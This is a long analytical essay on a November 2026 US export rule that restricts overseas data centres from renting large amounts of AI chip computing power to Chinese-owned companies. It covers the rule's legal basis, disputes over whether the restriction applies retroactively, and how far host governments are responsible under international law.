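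BIS relies on chip sellers to get data centres to screen their customers. If a data centre's operator won't explain how it does this, the seller has to resolve that red flag, get a licence or cancel the sale. Otherwise, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. Having no information about the screening therefore counts against the seller, whereas under the ordinary knowledge standard it can help the seller.

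Refusing is not an offence under the rule, and some data centres will have good reasons to refuse, such as a contract or a local privacy law. A seller might be able to resolve the red flag another way, such as by having an independent auditor review the tenant list and report only the total computing power used by restricted companies. BIS would have to decide whether that was "sufficient information", a term vague enough to worry sellers.

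The presumption works only when a provider wants to buy more hardware. A company that filled its data centre in 2025 and has no plans to expand can ignore a seller's questions. It would still need a licence to rent a restricted tenant computing power above the threshold, but BIS would have to find out about the tenant some other way.

### Existing tenants and recommender systems

Providers that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough. If INF Tech was still using the Jakarta racks when the rule took effect, this deadline would apply to whoever supplies them.

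BIS does not define "significant volume", though it presumably means more than 12 million TPP. A provider that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", but it is unclear which law it would be breaking if its tenant, chips and contract had not changed. WilmerHale observe that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. The threat is still credible, because BIS can restrict a company's future supplies without first proving a violation.

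BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to Chinese companies, and the difference is a problem for the argument that renting and owning are equivalent. One possible justification is that a licence for rented chips can include conditions that the provider enforces, such as a limit on capacity or a ban on certain kinds of training.

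The government also allows some chip sales directly to China. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its Hopper data centre products there in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). At the $35,000 a chip implied by the Lui case, that would be about 69,000 chips, roughly 90 times the rental threshold of 758 H100s. That threshold can still make sense, because the sales to China needed licences and the new control gives BIS a similar opportunity to approve or refuse large rentals.

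Section 744.24 does not require a licence for computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services and content, such as the next video in an app or the next item in an online shop. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exclusion covers systems designed and used only for ranking or suggesting, and does not cover any that generate text, images, software or other new content. The supplier must report details to BIS, including the customer, the computing power provided and the checks it carried out.

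Chips rented for ordinary commercial work can also train a language model. A Chinese-owned shopping app could rent 5,000 H100s to run recommendations during the day and train a model on them at night. The provider might notice a change in power use or network traffic, but it usually has no right to read its customer's code. A contract that allowed audits would help.

BIS's text also appears to contradict itself. According to a passage Katten found in the rule's introduction, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. Katten recommends that companies confirm the exclusion is available before relying on it.

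### What BIS can do to a provider with no American presence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have as much trouble collecting a fine from a cloud provider with no American assets as from a foreign reseller, so the more serious threat is to cut off the provider's supplies. BIS says it will consider adding foreign persons involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily prohibiting exports to them.

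A violation could also put the provider in default on its loans. Katten advises lenders to add export control checks and to expand the events that count as a default, so a bank might be able to demand early repayment after a violation. That could be worse than a fine for a provider that has borrowed heavily to buy chips.

BIS has less leverage over a cloud provider after it carries out its threat to cut off new American chips. The provider keeps the chips it has, and they go on working. It may also have less reason to turn Chinese tenants away once it has lost access to new American hardware. BIS therefore gets most of the benefit from the threat before carrying it out, while the provider still hopes to expand.

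### Small tenants and hidden owners

A restricted company that stays below 12 million TPP can still train models. With perfect scaling, a job that takes 7,570 H100s one month would take 757 of them ten months. The limit would considerably slow a company trying to compete with the largest developers, but might not matter to one training a smaller, specialised model.

A company could also stay below the threshold by renting from several providers, such as ten unconnected data centres that each supply 750 H100s. It would find it hard to train one large model across them, and connecting them closely enough to do so might make them count as linked data centres. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can answer different users' requests. The threshold is therefore likely to be more effective against large training runs than against a Chinese AI service with customers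 around the world.

Hidden ownership is probably the more serious weakness. A Chinese company could set up a tenant in Singapore with a local owner on paper and pay the bills through another firm. A provider that made sensible checks and was deceived would not be in violation, because a violation requires knowledge. The people behind OBON's orders allegedly fooled a server maker's auditors, and renting involves less paperwork because there are no goods to ship.

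Cloud providers have one advantage over chip sellers in their continuing relationship with customers. A seller may deal with a customer for a few weeks, while a provider can watch payments, support requests and login locations for years. A provider should be suspicious if the engineers at a supposedly local start-up always connect from Shanghai. The engineers can hide their location, but they have to do so every day they connect.

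BIS can also act on information the companies lack. The rule lets it impose a licence requirement on specified items by informing a party that they present an unacceptable risk of restricted use. If American intelligence identified a tenant as a front, BIS could notify the companies supplying the provider without publishing the evidence. This partly answers Huang's complaint that the government expects sellers to recognise threats it has not told them about.

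### Data centres inside the United States

The control applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which involve a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that never leave the United States. An American cloud company could need a licence to rent 758 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese-owned tenant, but not to rent the same number in Virginia to the same tenant. Sanctions and other laws may still rule out particular customers.

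If the worry is the training run, its location should make little difference. The better defence of the gap is that American officials can serve a warrant on a data centre in Virginia, examine its records and order it to stop, while in Malaysia they depend on the provider and the local authorities. But they can use those powers only if they know about the tenant, and section 744.24 requires no licence application that would alert them.

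The gap may also benefit American cloud providers at the expense of foreign ones. A Malaysian provider that has to refuse a customer could reasonably complain if an American competitor then accepts that customer.

### The cost to lawful providers

Ordinary cloud computing remains outside the control, and Katten note that data centres in places such as Europe can continue to buy American hardware for ordinary customers. Most providers will have no restricted tenant near the threshold, but they will still have to show this to their suppliers, which means researching who owns every significant customer and keeping the results up to date.

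Large companies can spread the expense over thousands of tenants. A small provider may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a Chinese shareholder, including firms the rule does not restrict. It may also lose resellers who won't disclose their customers, some of whom only want to keep their client lists from rivals.

The current shortage of computing power means that refusing a customer costs a cloud provider less. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Observer reports that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. A provider that turns away a Chinese customer can probably find another customer. But high rents also make prohibited customers more tempting, because a company with few lawful alternatives may offer even more.

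These prices may not last. If rents fall, a provider with half-empty racks and a loan to repay would lose much more by turning a customer away, and would have a stronger reason not to look closely at who owned its best customer.

### Disagreement inside the government and early responses

According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale read the announcement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The outside drafting could affect enforcement, since BIS officials will have to interpret and apply a text they did not write.

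Early advice from law firms has focused on the details of the rule. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up computing power are important subjects for companies to raise in public comments. Providers have a practical reason to raise them, because the rule is unclear about separate tenants, and whether many providers need a licence depends on how those tenants are treated.

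BIS will have little time to respond to comments, which close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing providers must have their licences. A provider with a large Chinese tenant cannot safely wait to see whether BIS changes the text, so it has to apply under the current wording or start winding down the contract.

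## The dispute over whether renting computing power was already restricted

In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS claimed that section 744.23 of the EAR had covered some rentals of computing power since 2023. If so, a company that knowingly sold chips to a data centre serving mainly one Chinese tenant may have broken the law, even though BIS's published advice seemed to allow such deals.

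### The cloud computing opinions of 2009 and 2014

In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS took the view that cloud computing falls outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. An advisory opinion is a letter that answers a question about how the rules apply.

BIS took a similar approach to software, according to the law firm Wiley. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

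These opinions concern dealings between a provider and its tenant. They don't settle whether a server maker needs a licence to supply the provider when the maker knows that a Chinese company will use most of the hardware. BIS's claim about the past depends on the distinction between renting out hardware and supplying it to the provider.

### The words "for an entity"

Section 744.23(a)(3) dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, which introduced the headquarters test. The section applies to advanced chips sent "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

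In the simplest case, the entity receives the chips itself. But "for" can also cover chips delivered to someone else. If a Malaysian operator orders 500 servers because a Shanghai company has agreed to rent all of them, the operator is arguably buying them for that company.

The rule did not expressly apply these words to rented computing power (National Law Review, 2026). BIS also asked the public how to address cloud services used to train AI (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors*, 2023). That request suggests BIS did not think it had dealt with cloud computing in general. It is weaker evidence about a tenant that takes over most of a data centre, because BIS may have considered that case covered and wanted advice only on the rest.

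### The 2024 proposal and the May 2025 guidance

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who might be training large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalised it.

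The proposal would not have banned Chinese companies from renting chips, and it relied on the President's emergency economic powers instead of ECRA. These facts are weak evidence that BIS doubted section 744.23 covered cloud services, because the plan grew out of a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers using American servers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most advanced AI models' "weights", the numbers a model learns in training. A cloud provider might then have needed a licence to let a Chinese customer download a model the customer had trained on rented chips. BIS abandoned this control along with the rest of the rule.

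On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that decision, BIS also issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. It warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips might need a licence to start such work.

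Both sides can use this guidance. It helps BIS because it shows that the agency treated a new training job as a possible in-country transfer eighteen months before the November 2026 rule. But BIS also tied the warning to weapons and military intelligence. If section 744.23 already covered a Chinese company that used most of a data centre for any purpose, BIS missed an obvious opportunity to say so.

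### The 50% test

BIS now says that its control "has never been limited" to cases in which the restricted company receives or uses the chips directly. Holland & Knight quote two situations in which, according to BIS, an exporter sends chips "for" such a company:

- The company is the direct or indirect purchaser.
- The company is the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with "greater than 50 percent of total compute".

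The first is fairly close to the ordinary meaning of the words. If a Chinese company pays for servers and a Malaysian operator only houses them, the seller has supplied them for the Chinese company. The second is harder to find in the 2023 text, which gives no percentage and does not mention remote users.

The test also differs from the one in section 744.24, which depends on the amount of computing power and not on the tenant's share of the data centre. A rental can therefore need a licence under one section but not the other, as these examples with a single restricted tenant show:

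| H100s in the data centre | H100s the tenant uses | Tenant's share | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | No licence needed | Licence needed |

The smallest rental in the table could face the strictest review, because the presumption of denial generally applies to sales for Chinese-owned companies outside China but not to applications under section 744.24. The exclusion for recommender systems is in section 744.24, so it may not help a shopping app that uses most of a data centre.

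It is also unclear what "total compute" includes. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, rented every chip in the racks that Indosat bought. Its share was 100% if only those racks count, but could be much lower if everything in the building counts. BIS's wording refers to "an entity", which leaves open whether three unrelated Chinese tenants using 20% each would count as one primary user.

Nvidia has adopted a similar limit. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia indicated it would not sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had told data centre operators about the limit earlier in November, probably before BIS released the rule. Nvidia may have known about BIS's interpretation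 in advance, or may have decided that a data centre with mostly Chinese customers was too risky.

### Why export lawyers object

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centre deals "significant but contestable". The article in National Law Review objects more strongly, arguing that BIS has made the restriction retroactive.

Other law firms differ on how clearly the earlier rules allowed remote access. Wiley says that export controls did not bar data centres from providing it before the November rule. Jones Day refers to a gap that "previously allowed" it, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also describes a gap in the earlier controls. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney is more cautious, saying that the old rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access, and WilmerHale calls the question "less settled".

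These firms advise chip and cloud companies, so they have a professional interest in reading the old rules narrowly. Their agreement that the law was at best unclear still matters, because companies rely on such lawyers to tell them when they need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made its own argument harder to defend by calling section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not go as far. BIS can reply that they stopped at the 50% mark, and that the new section extends them to tenants with a smaller share of a large data centre. That reply is consistent, but the public could not have known about the 50% mark before November 2026.

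### Past deals and voluntary disclosure

The October 2023 rule took effect on 17 November 2023. The five-year time limit means that BIS has until at least November 2028 to bring charges over any sale since then.

Section 744.23 depends on what the seller knew, so a seller that did not know who would rent its chips has a good defence. A seller that knew but thought the deal was legal has a weaker defence, because a mistake about the law does not usually prevent a civil fine. Criminal charges would be much harder to prove, since a company that relied on BIS's own opinions could plausibly say it never meant to break the law.

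BIS says that companies in violation of its interpretation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Suppose a server maker sold $40 million of servers to a Malaysian data centre in March 2024, knowing that a Chinese-owned tenant had reserved 60% of the site. If BIS treated the case as non-egregious, its guidelines would give these starting ranges:

- Company discloses the sale: up to $20 million
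- Company does not disclose it: up to $40 million

If both fines were at the top of their ranges, a company would expect disclosure to save money only if it thought there was more than a 50% chance that BIS would otherwise discover the sale and win the case. BIS can also treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to increase the fine. But disclosing would give BIS evidence against the company under an interpretation that a court might reject.

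Servicing illegally exported items is also banned. If the server maker accepts that its 2024 sale was illegal, it may therefore need BIS's permission to repair those servers, in addition to any fines.

Data centre operators face a similar problem. A provider that applies for a licence by the February 2027 deadline will have to tell BIS about its Chinese tenants. If one of those tenants has used more than half the site since 2024, the application could expose both the provider and the company that sold it the chips.

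### Would a court require fair notice?

A company could argue that BIS cannot punish it under an interpretation it had no reasonable way of knowing. American courts have accepted this argument against other agencies. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules on toxic chemicals, but cancelled a $25,000 fine because General Electric had not had fair notice of that reading. A court could likewise let BIS apply the 50% test to new sales but bar it from fining companies for earlier ones.

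The Supreme Court showed a similar concern in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), an overtime pay case. It refused to defer to a new Labor Department interpretation, partly because the department had not challenged the industry's practice for decades. BIS's silence about large Chinese tenants lasted only three years, so companies would have a weaker case on that point.

Companies could also cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the 2023 request for comments and the narrower warning of May 2025. BIS would reply that the words "for an entity" were in the regulations all along and that a company unsure of their meaning could have asked. That reply would be strongest against a seller whose Chinese customer chose and paid for the servers. It would be much weaker against a seller whose customer rented 55% of its capacity to a Chinese tenant, because nobody could have worked out the 50% threshold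 from the 2023 text.

A challenge to how BIS adopted the rule would probably fail. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirements to consult the public and delay a new rule's effective date, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. Fair notice is a constitutional protection, so this exemption does not remove it.

The argument is most useful to sellers that BIS tries to fine. It is less useful to a foreign data centre operator that fears losing its chip supply, because BIS can restrict future exports without proving a past violation.

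### Can BIS control a service?

It is also unclear whether ECRA allows BIS to regulate rentals even in future. The statute mainly covers items. It also lets BIS restrict some services by Americans, such as support for nuclear weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence, but that power would not cover a Malaysian company renting chips to a Chinese retailer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches the licence requirement to the chip, so it does not have to claim a general power over cloud services. This works well when a server maker ships new hardware, because the shipment is an export or reexport and BIS has long restricted exports based on their use. The customer screening required by its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses the same approach.

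The argument is weaker for chips that are already in a data centre, because BIS has to show that a new tenant changes their end use. The operator could answer that their end use is still cloud computing, as it was before the tenant arrived.

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts must decide for themselves what a statute means and can no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the text is ambiguous. If the operator won, BIS could still require licences for new deliveries, but might lose control over chips that data centres already had. Existing providers could then take on Chinese tenants, at least until they needed more hardware.

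### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle this question by giving the Commerce Department power over remote access itself. BIS would no longer have to argue that a new tenant changes the use of a chip. It could probably also require licences for chips inside the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but ABP Live reported on 17 November that the Senate had not. It does not appear to have become law since, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the Senate does not pass it.

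WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Companies can use this support to challenge BIS's claims about its past authority, though agencies also support legislation to remove doubts about powers they believe they already have. The bill would not ban any rentals by itself, since BIS would still have to write rules using the new authority.

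In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, to address providers' lack of legal protection when they report a suspicious customer. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors said that customers barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). They were mainly concerned with American cloud providers, so their view does not directly contradict BIS's reading of section 744.23. The bill asks much less of providers than the 2024 proposal did, because a company that prefers not to know its customers' identities would have nothing to report.

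## The case for holding host governments responsible

The bills before Congress would give BIS more authority over chips and cloud services, but no American law can give BIS officers police powers in Malaysia. If a distributor there sends servers on to Shanghai, only the Malaysian authorities can search its warehouse, make its bank hand over payment records or arrest its manager. On this view, punishing sellers and cloud providers will never be enough unless host governments also act.

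BIS can inspect a foreign buyer only if the host government allows it. This was a particular problem in China, where the government kept refusing to schedule visits on time, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022). In October 2022 BIS made clear that it could put a company on the Entity List if the company's government was blocking checks. Two months later it took 25 Chinese companies off its Unverified List, which names buyers it has been unable to check, because China had let the visits go ahead, and moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had not. Threatening to restrict companies can therefore change their government's behaviour, at least if the government wants them to keep trading with the United States.

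A host state's powers have limits too. If a Singapore broker buys servers in Taiwan and has them delivered to Malaysia, Singapore can seize the broker's records but not the servers. Police also need an offence under local law to investigate. The argument therefore depends on host states making diversion a crime, and international law gives them little reason to do so.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

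The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signing anything.

A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and also breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct is not normally attributable, but there are exceptions:

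| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Would it cover a reseller that diverts chips? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Government bodies and officials, at any level | Only if the reseller is part of the government |
| 5 | Bodies with legal power to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it | No, because selling servers is ordinary commerce |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Only if the state was behind the diversion itself |
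| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Only if the government accepts the diversion as its own act |

State ownership alone does little to make a government responsible for what a company does. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for its ticket sales. A state-owned telecoms company that rents chips to a Chinese tenant is in much the same position as the railway selling tickets. The state would be responsible, however, if it used its ownership specifically to get the chips to that tenant.

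Financial support alone does not make a government legally responsible for everything the recipient does. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had heavily subsidised the contra rebels, but it did not attribute all their conduct to the United States because that required proof of "effective control" over the operations in question. Giving a data centre cheap land and tax breaks falls far short of such control.

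Under Article 11, a government's approval alone does not make private conduct an act of the state. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, but their action became Iran's only after Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. A trade minister who merely defended a local reseller in a speech would not make the reseller's shipments acts of the state.

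Attribution is easier if an official helps the smuggler. Under Article 7, an official's conduct counts as the state's even if it exceeds the official's authority or breaks local law, and this covers taking bribes, according to the Commission's commentary. A customs officer who accepts money to clear mislabelled servers is therefore acting for the state under international law. The United States would still have to identify an obligation that the state breached by clearing the servers.

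### When a state must prevent private harm

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It relied partly on a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States" (quoted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case*, 2016).

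The Court did not assume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But Britain could not freely gather evidence in territory that Albania controlled, so the Court allowed it to rely on indirect evidence. The United States could ask for the same allowance, since it cannot search Malaysian warehouses.

Later cases have developed this into a duty of due diligence. Under the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change, due diligence over environmental harm requires states to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to apply them vigilantly (Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*). A state that takes these steps does not break the law just because a private company causes harm anyway. The opinion is not binding, though Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) describes it as an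 authoritative interpretation of the law.

The argument fails for chips because the United States would have to identify a right of its own that the shipment infringed, even if it could show that the host government knew. If the Malaysian official who was emailed in the Lui case told his ministry that the 27 servers had gone to China, and it did nothing, the United States could make a good case that Malaysia knew. British ships had a right to pass through the Corfu Channel, and embassies have a right to protection, but the United States has no general right to have other countries obey its export licences. International law also does not forbid Chinese companies to own AI chips.

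The position would be different if the chips were used to attack another country. A government that knowingly let a local data centre continue a cyberattack on American hospitals could be responsible under the *Corfu Channel* principle. Its responsibility would come from tolerating the attack, whether or not the chips had a licence.

### Does any treaty require states to enforce American chip licences?

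No general treaty requires host governments to enforce another country's export controls on chips. The closest global obligation is UN Security Council Resolution 2397 of 2017, which requires every member state to stop the supply to North Korea of machinery in customs categories that include computers and chips. If a Malaysian company tried to send AI servers to Pyongyang, Malaysia would have to stop it whatever BIS had decided. There is no similar embargo on China, which could veto one.

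Some states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each member decides for itself whether to license a sale.

A government can still promise to help in a bilateral agreement. Malaysia did so in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025, in which it committed to align with American export controls and stop Malaysian companies from undermining them. These commitments would be binding if the agreement were in force, but its legal status is uncertain. They would also bind only Malaysia, and smugglers could move to a country that had made no such promise.

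### The Khan network

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran a uranium enrichment laboratory for the Pakistani state, secretly supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with technology for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. His network used private workshops in several countries and traders in Dubai. In October 2003 the United States and its allies had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy. It was taking Libya centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering.

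The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's police investigated and accepted that it had not known their actual purpose. The government denied any involvement and did not prosecute the company. In May 2004 it detained B. S. A. Tahir, the broker who had arranged the contract, under a security law that allowed detention without trial, and it released him in 2008.

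Pakistan also blamed individuals. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said the government had never authorised his activities. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for five years but refused to let American or international investigators question him directly. Khan later retracted his confession.

Under the Commission's articles, Pakistan's denial was the weaker of the two. Khan ran a state laboratory, and his sales could count as Pakistan's acts if he made them in his official capacity, even without permission. But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was unclear which obligation it had breached. Malaysia had joined the treaty, which restricts supplies of enrichment equipment, but the supplier was a private company that said its customer had deceived it. An AI chip reseller is much more like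 the Malaysian company than like Khan, and no treaty restricts what it sells.

Neither government faced serious punishment. In June 2004 the United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, designated it a major non-NATO ally. In January 2009 the United States sanctioned Khan, Tahir and others in the network, but not either government.

The more lasting result was new legislation. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2007, the year BIS proposed a special category for countries where it feared diversion. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, shortly before its prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. The dates suggest that American pressure helped, though Malaysia's law came more than six years after the seizure of the *BBC China*.

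### Two ways to bind states

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* links it to the Khan revelations in February of that year and to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Because the Council acted under its binding powers, the resolution applied even to states that had not joined the relevant treaties.

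The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires states to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports of related materials, including goods passing through their territory, and the financing and transport of those exports. They must check end users and set penalties for violations. If Malaysia had such a system for AI chips, its own prosecutors could charge a reseller without enforcing American law.

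The resolution does not require states to control chips in general. According to the WTO, neither the resolution nor the committee that monitors it requires states to adopt any particular control list. A state could list AI chips because they can help design nuclear weapons, but the resolution gives it no reason to block the sale of servers to a Chinese shopping app. The committee also cannot punish a state that does little to comply.

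Some governments objected that the Council was making law for the whole world without their consent. Chatham House concludes that states must treat such a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the question. China would veto a similar resolution on chips sold to Chinese companies, so the United States would need a treaty or bilateral deals.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow special rules like this one to override the ordinary rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state.

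States carry out this duty through licences. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission. Swarm later paid $900,000 in a settlement with the regulator. The launch took place in India, but the United States still had a duty to supervise the company and could punish it at home.

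| | Ordinary rules | Resolution 1540 | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must do | No general duty to control the trade | Pass and enforce effective controls | Authorise and supervise private activity |
| Is a private company's act the state's responsibility? | Usually not | Not automatically | Yes |
| The same approach applied to a diverted server | The host state is not responsible | The host state is responsible if its controls were inadequate | The host state is responsible for the diversion itself |

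Resolution 1540, which requires states to adopt and enforce controls, suits the chip trade better than space law, which makes states responsible for private launches. Rocket launches are rare and hard to hide, while a distributor can relabel a pallet of servers within hours. Few governments would accept automatic responsibility for every reseller on their territory, but they might accept a duty to register large purchases, check end users and prosecute false declarations.

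### Pressure in place of a legal duty

The United States has acted without waiting for a treaty. Its November 2026 rule makes it harder for buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to get chips, whether or not a particular buyer has done anything wrong. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

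The United States can usually withhold chips without showing that a host government has broken international law, because it generally has no duty to supply them. It would need a prior breach to justify countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. Import restrictions are easier to challenge because they may conflict with trade agreements, although those agreements often contain national security exceptions.

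DBS, a Singapore bank, estimates that the five countries have about 5.5 gigawatts of operational data centre capacity, or 7% to 9% of the world total (The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*). Data centre and cloud projects made up about 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

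The effect on the wider economy looks much smaller. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, modelled a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of ongoing construction, and found that Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. A government could tolerate that loss, but the data centre industry would have a strong reason to lobby for better enforcement. Malaysia has said it will comply with the rule, and Singapore has said it does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' export controls.

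### The exemption for American companies

CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* lists Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among the American companies exempt from the new country-based licence. The exemption keeps much of the region's computing industry supplied while the US government puts pressure on everyone else. But according to figures from The Business Times, American companies account for only about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts of data centre power agreements in Malaysia, so most of the planned capacity may still need licences.

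The exemption also weakens the argument that the rule is only about diversion. A large American cloud company is probably a safer customer than an unknown start-up in Bangkok, but an American headquarters does not guarantee honesty. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American. A smuggler could try to use a similar company as the parent of a Malaysian buyer, leaving BIS to spot the problem in the exporter's monthly report after the chips had shipped. Requiring a minimum trading history or an independent audit for smaller American buyers would reduce that risk.

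Local cloud companies also have a complaint about fairness, because they need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can buy without one. If customers move to the American company, the host government may see the rule as industrial policy and be less willing to help enforce it.

### The UAE and the threat to other states

The UAE has better terms. It also needs licences for advanced chips, but Holland & Knight explain that transactions involving only certain preapproved entities are exempt. Licence applications for other transactions get a presumption of approval. A&O Shearman trace part of this treatment to a separate July 2026 rule called "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates".

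In return, the UAE had promised in May 2025, as part of an AI partnership with Washington, to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. This exchange gives other governments a reason to make similar promises. It is less clear that better enforcement earned the UAE its terms, since it was also offering large investments in the United States.

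The Bureau of Industry and Security lists a lower status in the American export control system among the possible consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion". This could affect far more than AI chips, because a country's status determines which licence exceptions its companies can use for other controlled goods.

A government that hides a smuggler's records plainly tolerates evasion. That charge is harder to make against a government whose customs service is short of staff, or whose courts require more evidence than American intelligence agencies will share. BIS would have a fairer basis for sanctions if it first gave the government specific information and a reasonable time to act. That would also bring its policy closer to the *Corfu Channel* test, which depends on what the state knew.

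Host governments also have to consider China's response. Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that in May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned companies that implementing American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A Malaysian data centre that turns away a Chinese tenant could face a similar accusation. Malaysia's government might find it easier to require checks on all large customers under Malaysian law than to enforce a rule aimed at Chinese ones.

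### Proposals for an international compute agreement

The Biden administration tried to bargain with governments directly through the AI Diffusion Rule's country limits, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. It offered to double the limit for any country whose government signed an agreement on export controls and technology security. BIS abandoned the rule before it was clear how many governments would accept.

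In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a more formal system. An international body would certify whether a country had adopted and enforced agreed standards for AI, and each country would apply the standards to its own companies through national law. Members would restrict exports of AI chips to uncertified countries and refuse to import products that used AI from those countries. A Malaysian reseller would then be answerable to a Malaysian regulator, and Malaysia would risk losing access to chips if the regulator did nothing.

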